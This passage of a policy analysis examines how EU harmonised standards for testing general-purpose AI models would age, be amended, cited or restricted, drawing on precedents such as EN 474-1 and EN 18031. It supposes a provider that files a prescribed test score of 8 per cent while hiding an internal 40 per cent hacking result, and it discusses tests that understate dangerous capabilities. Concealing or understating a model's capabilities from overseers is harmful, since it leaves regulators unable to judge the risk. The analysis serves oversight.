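If the Commission had requested a standard built around FrontierMath Tier 4 on the day the test launched, and the standard had progressed at the pace of EN 18286, its citation would have appeared in December 2028, 27 months after models saturated the test. At the average pace, it would have appeared in August 2031, almost five years after saturation. Even at the four-year average that the Commission hopes for, it would not have appeared until July 2029.

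Starting with a finished draft would not have helped much. If the public enquiry had opened on launch day and the remaining steps had taken as long as they did for EN 18286, the Commission would have cited the standard in July 2026. Epoch had replaced the problems a month earlier, and the new set was saturated two months later.

This is strong evidence against naming particular benchmarks in a cited standard. Even with the quickest process on record, a test would have only a few months of useful life left, and the time horizon tasks would have reached their limit before the Commission finished checking the text.

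### What the arithmetic leaves out

The three tests are not a random sample. They are well known partly because they quickly stopped being useful, and FrontierMath and SWE-bench measure abilities that AI companies work hard to improve. A test of whether a model gives amateurs useful help with a laboratory technique might stay useful for longer, but nobody has followed such tests for long enough to know.

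Saturation is also less harmful in a safety test than in a comparison between models. Under the benchmark clause sketched earlier, a provider may record that its model lacks the ability to hack if the model solves fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks. If the model solves all of them, the provider cannot use that clause and has to treat the model as dangerous, even though the test no longer separates strong models from very strong ones.

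A standard ages more dangerously when better ways of bringing out a model's ability appear and the standard does not require them. OpenAI almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games by turning on two settings. If a standard for testing hacking ability had prescribed the old settings, a provider could have followed it exactly and reported about a third of what the model could do. The months in the table don't measure this problem, because a test can fail in this way long before any model saturates it, and possibly before the standard is published.

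Process rules age much more slowly. A provider should keep its final test tasks apart from the ones it uses to adjust prompts, report the number of attempts, give a confidence interval and keep the logs. All of this was good advice before large language models existed. If the Commission had requested a standard on such practices in 2023, the text would still be useful today. If the standard took six years to arrive, providers and the AI Office would have to manage without common rules in the meantime, but the rules would probably not be out of date.

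Performance conditions fall between the two. The requirement that human specialists solve most of the tasks may hold for many years. But a rule that lets providers stop improving their elicitation after three attempts with little gain depends on how current models respond to extra effort, and could need changing after the next generation of models.

### Changing a standard after citation

A committee can correct a published standard with an amendment, which changes particular clauses, or a new edition, which replaces the whole text. The Official Journal has listed the standard on the mechanical properties of toys as EN 71-1:2014+A1:2018, meaning the 2014 edition with an amendment from 2018. The dates matter because the presumption of conformity applies to the version the Commission has cited and does not pass automatically to a newer one.

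A changed standard goes through most of the original procedure again, from drafting and enquiry to a new citation. Small corrections can be drafted faster because there is less to write and argue about, but the later stages take time however short the amendment is.

The Commission usually lets the old and new versions of a harmonised standard overlap. According to its Blue Guide, both can give a presumption of conformity during a transitional period, after which only the new version does. A toy maker needs this time because it may have moulds, stock and test certificates that fit the old version.

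Suppose a cited evaluation standard requires at least ten attempts per task, and researchers show in January 2028 that testers need fifty to find some dangerous abilities. If the committee takes six months to draft an amendment, and the steps from enquiry to citation take a year as they did for EN 18286, the Commission would cite the amended version in July 2029. If both versions then give the presumption of conformity for a year, a provider could keep it with ten attempts per task until July 2030, two and a half years after the research appeared.

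The overlap between the old and new standards is the easiest part of this delay to shorten. An AI model provider has no factory equipment to replace, and rerunning a test with more attempts takes computing power and staff time but seldom requires a new product. Signatories to the Code already update their reports on their most capable models about every six months, so an overlap of similar length would let a provider make the change at its next update. The Commission could also allow no overlap if the old method were clearly unsafe.

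The emergency measures for JTC 21 rely heavily on revision, since they leave comments from the enquiry to the next version. Software companies also release products and fix faults later, but they can usually send out a fix within days. A corrected standard has to go through enquiry and citation again before it gives providers a presumption of conformity.

### Why a cited standard cannot follow a web page

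The quickest way to keep tests up to date would be for the standard to refer to an online list. A clause could require providers to run "the tests currently listed" by the network of AI safety institutes, and the institutes could replace a bad test overnight.

Standards refer to other documents in two ways. A dated reference names one version, such as a test method as published in 2024, so later changes to that document do not affect the standard. An undated reference means the latest version, whatever it contains. Engineers often prefer undated references because they keep a standard current without further work.

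An undated reference to a test in a harmonised standard would let whoever maintains the test change the standard's legal effect. The tasks a provider must run to be presumed compliant could change without national bodies voting on the new ones, the public being able to object in an enquiry, or the Commission checking them against the law. The Commission's reviewers therefore look for dated references in the clauses that support a presumption of conformity.

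The *James Elliott* judgment adds to the problem, because the Court relied partly on the Commission's control over what it cites. The Commission would not have that control over a list that its owner could change at any time. There would also be disputes about which list applied on the day a provider ran its tests, especially if testing took several weeks.

Dated references avoid these problems but bring back the problem of outdated versions. If a standard had referred to the original version of FrontierMath, providers following it would have been tied to that version even after Epoch published the corrections. They could have used the corrected version, but they would then have had to show that it was equivalent or give up the presumption of conformity for that clause.

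The layered standard described earlier avoids the difficulty by keeping the list of tests outside the presumption of conformity. The AI Office could publish the list as guidance and change it at any time. Providers would still have a strong practical reason to use the listed tests, since an official would find it awkward to criticise a provider for following the AI Office's own advice.

### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

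On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. In a call for views on the revision (European Commission, 2025), it had listed delays in standard-setting among the main barriers in the single market and promised a faster process.

The proposal would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, by the Commission's own estimate. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) gives the main measures:

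- clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests;
- interim deliverables, which could support conformity while the full standard is still in preparation;
- greater use of outside technical specifications, "under defined conditions and safeguards";
- contributions from other standards organisations where the need is urgent or highly specialised;
- common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure".

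The Italian news service Eunews describes the deadlines as binding and says the Commission would track progress with performance indicators and a digital platform. The Commission would have to consult CEN, CENELEC and ETSI before sending a request to another body. Businesses would save an estimated €300 million a year in compliance costs. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission also wants an Expert Centre on European Standardisation to provide strategic direction.

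The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC support faster standards but argue that several parts of the proposal could weaken the system it is meant to improve, according to a statement that appears in Area C's *Europa, necessario sistema di normazione solido e non frammentato*. They want legislators to build on existing structures and avoid parallel routes. They have an interest in this because other bodies would compete with them for the Commission's requests, but separate drafting bodies could also produce conflicting texts.

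Three organisations that represent small firms made a similar objection. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) reports that Small Business Standards, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation want the Commission to use common specifications and the new "Designated Standards Development Organisations" only as a last resort. They also worry that free access to standards will take money from the system that pays for small firms' experts. But SMEunited's president welcomed the possibility of citing technical specifications, which are quicker to produce than full standards, because small firms could get a presumption of conformity sooner. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which the three published in December, again supports the objectives and calls for stronger representation of small firms.

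Open-source groups were more enthusiastic. Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, supports more agile and modern processes. She lists the old Regulation's limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, "particularly software", among the reasons for the reform. Her argument applies even more strongly to AI evaluation, because evaluators change their methods at least as fast as most software firms change their products.

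### What the new tools would do for evaluation

The standards bodies missed the deadline in the first AI request. A binding deadline might have more effect, but experts cannot agree on a pass mark by a set date if the evidence for it does not exist. They would have to choose a number without evidence or deliver a vague text. Evaluators already mostly agree on rules for reporting and documentation, so a binding deadline for those could stop a committee from spending years on wording.

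Under the AI Act, a missed deadline can also allow the Commission to adopt common specifications, so a shorter deadline would make that option available sooner. Whether that is desirable depends on how well one thinks the Commission would write tests.

Interim deliverables look like the most useful of the new tools for evaluation. A committee could publish rules on logs, confidence intervals and separate final tasks within perhaps a year or two and leave elicitation for later. Providers would have common rules while the science developed, and the committee would learn from how providers applied those rules before writing the full standard.

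It is harder to decide how much legal protection an interim text should give. The Commission's announcement refers to texts that "support conformity", which could mean anything from useful evidence to a full presumption. SMEunited expects a presumption. If it is right, an interim text would shift the burden of proof just as a finished standard does, despite having had less scrutiny. This would carry little risk for reporting rules, but an interim test method should at least have an expiry date, so that providers could not rely on it indefinitely if the committee failed to agree on a successor.

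Much of the best work on evaluation comes from outside CEN and CENELEC, including NIST's draft on benchmarks and the guidance from the network of AI safety institutes. If the Commission could give these documents legal effect, a European committee would not have to spend years writing its own version. Someone would still have to decide which recommendations become requirements.

The Commission would also have to cite a fixed version, for the same reasons as with a web page. If NIST revised its document, the EU text would stay the same until the Commission reviewed the new version. Citing a NIST document could still be quicker than writing a European standard from scratch, but the Commission would depend on an American agency whose priorities can change with the government in Washington. The "defined conditions and safeguards" in the proposal would therefore matter a great deal.

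**Other drafting bodies.** Under the present rules, a text written by the taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed would give no presumption of conformity. If the Commission could designate such a group and send it a request, evaluators could write the standard themselves without having to learn how CEN works. Model evaluation fits the proposal's description of a "highly specialised" need better than most fields do.

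Designating a new organisation to draft standards would be the biggest change for evaluation, and it has the biggest risk. A body of specialists might draft quickly because it left out consumer groups, trade unions and small firms, whose participation in JTC 21 takes time and money to secure. The proposal strengthens the duty of European and national standards bodies to include such groups, but it is unclear how far that duty would apply to a new organisation. There are also so few independent evaluators that the drafters would often know the companies under evaluation or have worked for them.

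A general regulation that describes common specifications as a fallback would not obviously change the conditions that Article 41 of the AI Act sets for them. Their main advantage for evaluation is that the Commission could amend them by implementing act without waiting for a standards body, although member states would still have to vote.

The Commission also wants to put harmonised standards in free online repositories. According to Gândul, these make up about 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards. Smaller evaluators and university researchers, who are often best placed to find faults in a method, would no longer have to buy the text. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the proposal's recognition that standards need protection against mass data extraction. Such protection would do little to keep test tasks secret, since a developer needs only one copy of a standard to train a model on the tasks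 in it.

### When an evaluation standard could arrive

The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and they may change or remove the parts that would help evaluation most. If the Commission requested an evaluation standard soon, work on it would therefore start under the current rules.

If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the work went as fast as it did for EN 18286, the Commission would cite the standard in June 2030. This fits the date MLex gave as the earliest end to the legal uncertainty. Citation would come in early 2033 at the current average pace, or in January 2031 at the four-year average the Commission wants.

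The timetable for EN 18286 may be too optimistic a guide. Its drafters could build on decades of quality management in other industries, even though the Commission had rejected the closest international standard. A committee writing a standard on elicitation would have no such tradition. Reporting rules are closer to quality management and might well be finished on the faster timetable, if the Commission requested them separately and did not make them wait for agreement on the tests.

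## What happens when a presumption rests on a faulty test

Even on the fast timetable, the Commission would not cite an evaluation standard until about 2030, and evaluators would keep improving their methods after that. Eventually a provider will probably follow such a standard correctly and still miss something.

Suppose the Commission has cited a standard that contains the benchmark clause sketched earlier, which sets 200 hacking tasks, ten attempts at each and a pass mark of 20 per cent. In March a provider runs the test exactly as written. Its model solves 16 tasks, or 8 per cent, and the provider releases it in April. In September, university researchers give the same model better tools, and it solves 90 of the tasks, or 45 per cent. Nobody has yet used the model in an attack.

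### Who has to prove what

The provider has to show that it followed the standard before it can claim the presumption of conformity. If its logs show that it allowed five attempts per task or used an earlier version of the standard, there is no presumption for the AI Office to rebut. This is probably the easiest check an investigator can make.

If the logs are in order, the AI Office has to show that the evaluation still fell short of Article 55(1)(a). A toy inspector can rebut the presumption more easily, because a part that chokes a child proves that the toy failed. The researchers' 45 per cent result shows that the test missed an ability, but not that the provider failed to use protocols "reflecting the state of the art".

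Much then depends on when the better tools became available. If they were already in common use in January, the AI Office can argue that the standard was out of date by March and that the provider should have noticed. If researchers invented them in August, the provider did all that anyone could have asked in March. The Act does not specify whether the state of the art means the methods available when the model is tested, when it is released, or at any time while it is on the market.

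The Act also does not specify how strong the AI Office's evidence must be. *Earth Moving Machinery* (2015), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, interprets machinery law as requiring authorities to presume compliance "unless they have good reason to believe otherwise". Good reason is enough to open an investigation, but a court reviewing a large fine would probably expect stronger evidence.

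| Question | Who has to show it | Does the presumption help the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the provider follow the cited version of the standard? | Provider | No; it must establish this first |
| Did the evaluation still fall short of Article 55(1)(a)? | AI Office | Yes |
| Does the model pose a systemic risk now? | AI Office, normally through its own evaluation | No |
| Did the provider deal with the risk once it knew? | Provider | No |
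| Was a breach intentional or negligent? | Commission | Not formally, but following the standard is good evidence of care |

### Acting on the model first

The AI Office can deal with the danger without first rebutting the presumption, because the presumption concerns the provider's testing, not the model's safety. It can request documents on the day the researchers publish and then evaluate the model itself under Article 92. If that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request mitigation measures, such as limiting advanced hacking help to verified security firms. The AI Office and the Commission can take these steps without finding a breach.

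Article 93 ties mitigation measures to an evaluation by the AI Office, but does not expressly require an evaluation before a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission could therefore arguably request a withdrawal in September on the researchers' evidence alone. The provider would reply that a withdrawal is more drastic than mitigation and so cannot require less evidence. No court has yet ruled on this.

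The provider also has its own duty under Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a standard on evaluation methods would give no presumption of conformity with that duty. A provider that reads the researchers' paper and does nothing could therefore break the law in October, even though its March test still counts as sound. The duty to report serious incidents is less useful here because the Act defines such incidents by the harm they cause, and a laboratory finding has caused none.

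Article 93 also has a gap. It lets the Commission request measures to bring a provider into line with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55. This omission may be a drafting accident. If a provider's only failing were a poor evaluation, the Commission might have to rely on its other powers to get the test repeated.

### Whether the provider can be fined

A fine for the March evaluation is unlikely. Article 101 allows fines only if a provider acted intentionally or negligently, and a provider that followed an officially cited test has a good defence against a charge of negligence, even if the AI Office later rebuts the presumption.

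The answer is much weaker if the provider knew that the prescribed test understated its model's capability. Suppose its own product team had reached 40 per cent in February by turning on the memory features that customers use. This is plausible, since OpenAI found that two settings almost tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3. The provider then ran the prescribed test without those features and filed the 8 per cent score. It complied with the clause as written, but the AI Office could use the February result to rebut the presumption and to show intent. The Office may not find that result, however, unless it asks for the right documents.

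The Commission could more easily fine the provider for later conduct, such as failing to mitigate the risk after September, refusing access to the model, or ignoring a request to withdraw it. The standard would not protect the provider in any of these cases. The Act leaves open whether a successful rebuttal means that the provider had been in breach since April or only since the evidence appeared. This matters less for fines, which require intent or negligence, than it would for, say, a customer's claim for damages.

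### Ending the presumption for everyone

If the AI Office rebuts the presumption for one provider, the standard does not change. Every other provider that passes the 200 tasks is still presumed to conform, and the AI Office has to present its evidence again in each case until the Commission changes the standard's citation in the Official Journal.

A challenge usually starts with a formal objection from a member state or the European Parliament that a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, it can then maintain the reference, maintain it with a restriction, or withdraw it. A restriction removes the presumption from a particular clause or use and leaves the rest intact.

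Member states and the Parliament don't supervise general-purpose models, so they may have little evidence to object with, but the Commission may not need to wait for their objections. In November 2025 it reassessed a standard for the lifting devices on refuse lorries, together with its expert group on machinery. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/546* (2026) reports that they found the standard did not adequately protect workers from getting entangled in the lifting mechanism, for example while clearing up spilt rubbish. The decision mentions no objection from a member state or the Parliament. It removed the presumption for three safety requirements on the day it was published, with no transition period, but gave manufacturers until January 2027 to adapt to ordinary revisions of other standards.

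The European Commission had cited that standard in April 2022 after concluding that it met the safety requirements it covered (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621*, 2022). The Commission therefore had to correct its own assessment, as it would if a cited standard for evaluating AI models proved faulty.

The effect of a restriction on a model already on sale is unclear. A machinery manufacturer continually places new machines on the market, so a restriction soon affects what it sells, whereas a provider releases a model once and may offer it for a year or more. The Act does not settle whether the provider must test the model again when the old method loses its presumption, though the duty to mitigate risks may require this in practice.

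### Cigarettes: a method written into the law

The EU's 2014 directive on tobacco products limits the smoke from a cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. It also requires ISO tests that use a smoking machine to measure these amounts. Many filters have ventilation holes that dilute the smoke with air. Smokers cover some of these holes with their fingers and lips, but the machine leaves them open, so critics argue that it understates what people inhale.

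In 2018, the Dutch foundation Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, which opposes youth smoking, and other organisations asked the Dutch authorities to act against filter cigarettes that exceeded the limits in real use. The authorities refused, and a court in Rotterdam referred the dispute to the Court of Justice. In its judgment of 22 February 2022 (C-160/20), the Court upheld the provision that prescribes the ISO tests. It added that the EU could not enforce those tests against the general public until they were published in the Official Journal, but could enforce them against companies that had access to the text through the national standards bodies.

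The judgment came almost eight years after the directive and left the method in place. The directive allowed the Commission to adapt the tests to scientific developments, but the Commission had not yet replaced them.

The directive made the ISO tests compulsory, so the case did not involve a presumption. A manufacturer was right to use the tests, and nobody could rebut the result by showing what smokers inhale. A harmonised standard under Article 55 would be voluntary, and the AI Office could contest it with better evidence. The case shows the danger of writing a test into the legislation itself, which the AI Act does not do.

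### Earth-moving machinery: a blind spot in the test

The standard for diggers and loaders, EN 474-1, is closer to the supposed case. It relied on an international test, ISO 5006, to decide whether drivers could see enough. The trade magazine iVT International explained the 2006 version in December 2015. Testers checked what the driver could see at ground level on a circle 12 metres from the machine, and whether the driver could see a 1.5-metre post as they moved it around the machine one metre away. The test required no visibility between those two distances, and it allowed large blind spots behind the machine.

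The correction began when one person sent the European Parliament two petitions about fatal accidents in Germany. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015), the machines involved followed the standard EN 474-1. The Commission examined the standard with member state representatives and concluded that drivers of machines built to it could not see well enough to work without risk to themselves or others. It kept the standard's reference in the Official Journal but added a warning that the visibility clause gave no presumption of conformity. The warning took effect on 28 January 2015, 14 months after the Commission had cited that version of the standard, though the underlying test was older.

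According to CECE (2016), the European association of construction equipment makers, no national authority had acted against a machine over visibility. The association stressed that losing the presumption did not make the machines dangerous and meant only that manufacturers might have to do more than the standard's minimum. It had an interest in that reading, but the legal point is correct.

Repairing the standard took much longer than restricting it. Market surveillance authorities had asked CEN and ISO in early 2014 for five changes to the test, including a post only one metre high (KAN 2014). According to CECE's *Operators field of view*, a new version of ISO 5006 dealt with all five in 2017. But in April 2022 the Commission kept the visibility restriction for hydraulic excavators because it still did not think their drivers could work in complete safety. In August 2023 it cited a new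 edition of EN 474-1. The 2026 decision restricts that edition only on load tests, so the visibility restriction seems to have ended with the 2023 citation. If so, some manufacturers went without a presumption on visibility for more than eight years.

During those years manufacturers had to explain in their technical files how they had assessed the risk and what they had done about it. HSE accepted that many existing designs followed from the old test and could not change at once. It suggested that manufacturers include maps of the blind spots in the instructions, but a writer in iVT International doubted that this would prevent many accidents, because people seldom read manuals.

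### Connected devices: restrictions from the first day

The European Commission found the faults in EN 18031, a set of three cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment, before anyone could rely on the standards. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited all three with restrictions at the end of January 2025, six months before the legal requirements began to apply.

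All three standards allowed a manufacturer to let users go without a password. The Commission therefore ruled out the presumption for any product that uses this option. It also ruled out the presumption for connected toys and childcare devices where parents or guardians cannot control access. For equipment that handles money, it restricted the presumption because it considered none of the standard's methods for securing software updates sufficient alone.

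These restrictions have different consequences. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* says that a manufacturer that does not use the no-password option can still assess its own product. If the clause on updates for financial equipment applies, the manufacturer must use an outside assessor, whatever the product's design. According to the guidance, 24 bodies were competent to do this work.

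General-purpose models have no such fallback. If the Commission denied the presumption to a clause on hacking tests, the provider would use its own method and the AI Office would decide whether to review it.

The restrictions on EN 18031 prevented a faulty presumption but did not improve the standards. They were still in place when the Commission updated the list of radio standards in September 2026. The cybersecurity rules that these standards support will end on 11 December 2027, according to MLex's *EU says rules for radio equipment to be withdrawn in Dec. 2027*.

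### What carries over to AI models

| Case | Method takes legal effect | Authorities act | Delay | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | May 2014 | Court ruling, February 2022 | 93 months | Method upheld |
| Earth-moving machinery | November 2013 | January 2015 | 14 months | Visibility restriction apparently ended in August 2023 |
| Refuse lorries | April 2022 | March 2026 | 47 months | Restriction in place |
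| Connected devices | January 2025 | Same day | None | Restrictions still in place in September 2026 |

Fourteen months is a fairly quick correction for diggers, whose designs change slowly, but it could cover the whole commercial life of an AI model. Investigators could also count the digger accidents. French studies cited in KAN's *Standardization of earthmoving machinery* estimated that better direct visibility could have prevented about a third of them or made them much less severe. Deaths on building sites prompted the petitions about EN 474-1, and the faulty clause repeatedly allowed the same kind of accident.

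If a test misses one of a model's abilities, there may be no sign of the error until somebody uses that ability. Investigators might gradually trace a wave of convincing fraud messages to a model, but it is too dangerous to wait for evidence of harm when the ability could help someone make biological weapons.

Models have some advantages over diggers, though. Researchers can discover a missed ability without anyone getting hurt, as in the supposed case, if they have access and know where to look. A company that hosts its own model can also add safeguards or switch it off within hours, whereas nobody can quickly refit every digger in use. A provider loses that control once it has published the model's parameters, because anyone may have kept a copy.

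### Narrowing the presumption in advance

Supporters of early standards can point to EN 18031 and reply that the Commission need not choose between a full presumption and none. It could cite an evaluation standard with a notice such as this one, which is an illustration and comes from no actual decision:

> This standard does not confer a presumption of conformity with Article 55(1)(a) if the provider had a test result before release that was at least five percentage points higher than the result it reported on the same tasks. In clause 7, "ten attempts" shall be read as "at least fifty attempts". The reference is valid until 30 June 2031.

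Each sentence has some precedent. The first works like the password restriction, which removes the presumption from anyone who uses a weak option. The first would also have caught the provider that hid its result of 40 per cent. The second follows the 2026 decision on machinery. In that decision, the Commission changed how manufacturers must read the load values in EN 474-1 because the test put some inherently safe designs at a disadvantage. That case also shows that a faulty test can be too strict.

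The end date has the weakest precedent. In 2022 the Commission gave one version of EN 474-1 a presumption from 15 October 2021 to 11 October 2022, but only so that manufacturers had time to move to its successor. Setting an end date for a new standard would be a different use of the power. The Commission would have to explain why a standard that satisfies the law today will not do so in two years, and it could reasonably answer that evaluation methods change quickly.

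A notice has to be precise, which is why the one above refers to five points and not to a "materially" higher score. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2003* (2026) denied the presumption to a clause in a standard for citizens' band radio because the clause relied on subjective criteria with no specified limits. An evaluation standard that asked for "representative" tasks and "sufficient" elicitation could be denied the presumption for the same reason. The Commission's reviewers would therefore favour exact numbers, which are also the parts of an evaluation standard most likely to go out of date.

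Restricting a standard when it is cited also works only for faults that reviewers can see. A careful reader of EN 18031 can find the option to go without a password, but to find a hacking ability that a test misses, someone has to run the test on several models and then try harder than it requires to draw out the ability. The Commission cited the standards for diggers and refuse lorries without noticing faults that injured people, or could have, so its review of a hacking test would need laboratory testing as well as legal checks.

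### What fills the gap without a presumption

Refusing to cite a standard doesn't produce a better test either. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) note in *Standard Setting* that providers who do without harmonised standards may rely on books, guides, websites or legal opinions to interpret the Act. After 2015, digger manufacturers likewise had to decide for themselves what was safe enough, while authorities tried to produce guidance and the countries rewriting the international test could not agree on how far to change it.

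A provider's own hacking test might be much weaker than the 200-task test. It could use 20 tasks that the model has already seen and report no confidence interval. The AI Office would have the advantage of not having to rebut a presumption, but it would have to find the weak test among many unfamiliar ones. The Code reduces this problem for providers that sign it, though it leaves the choice of test largely to them.

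The damage a faulty standard does therefore depends largely on how quickly the AI Office can test models itself. With a capable laboratory, it could rebut a bad presumption within weeks and limit the damage. Without one, it would struggle equally to expose a faulty standard and a provider's faulty private test. A narrow standard would then at least guarantee some minimum of testing, while a broad one would let every provider make the same mistake with official approval.
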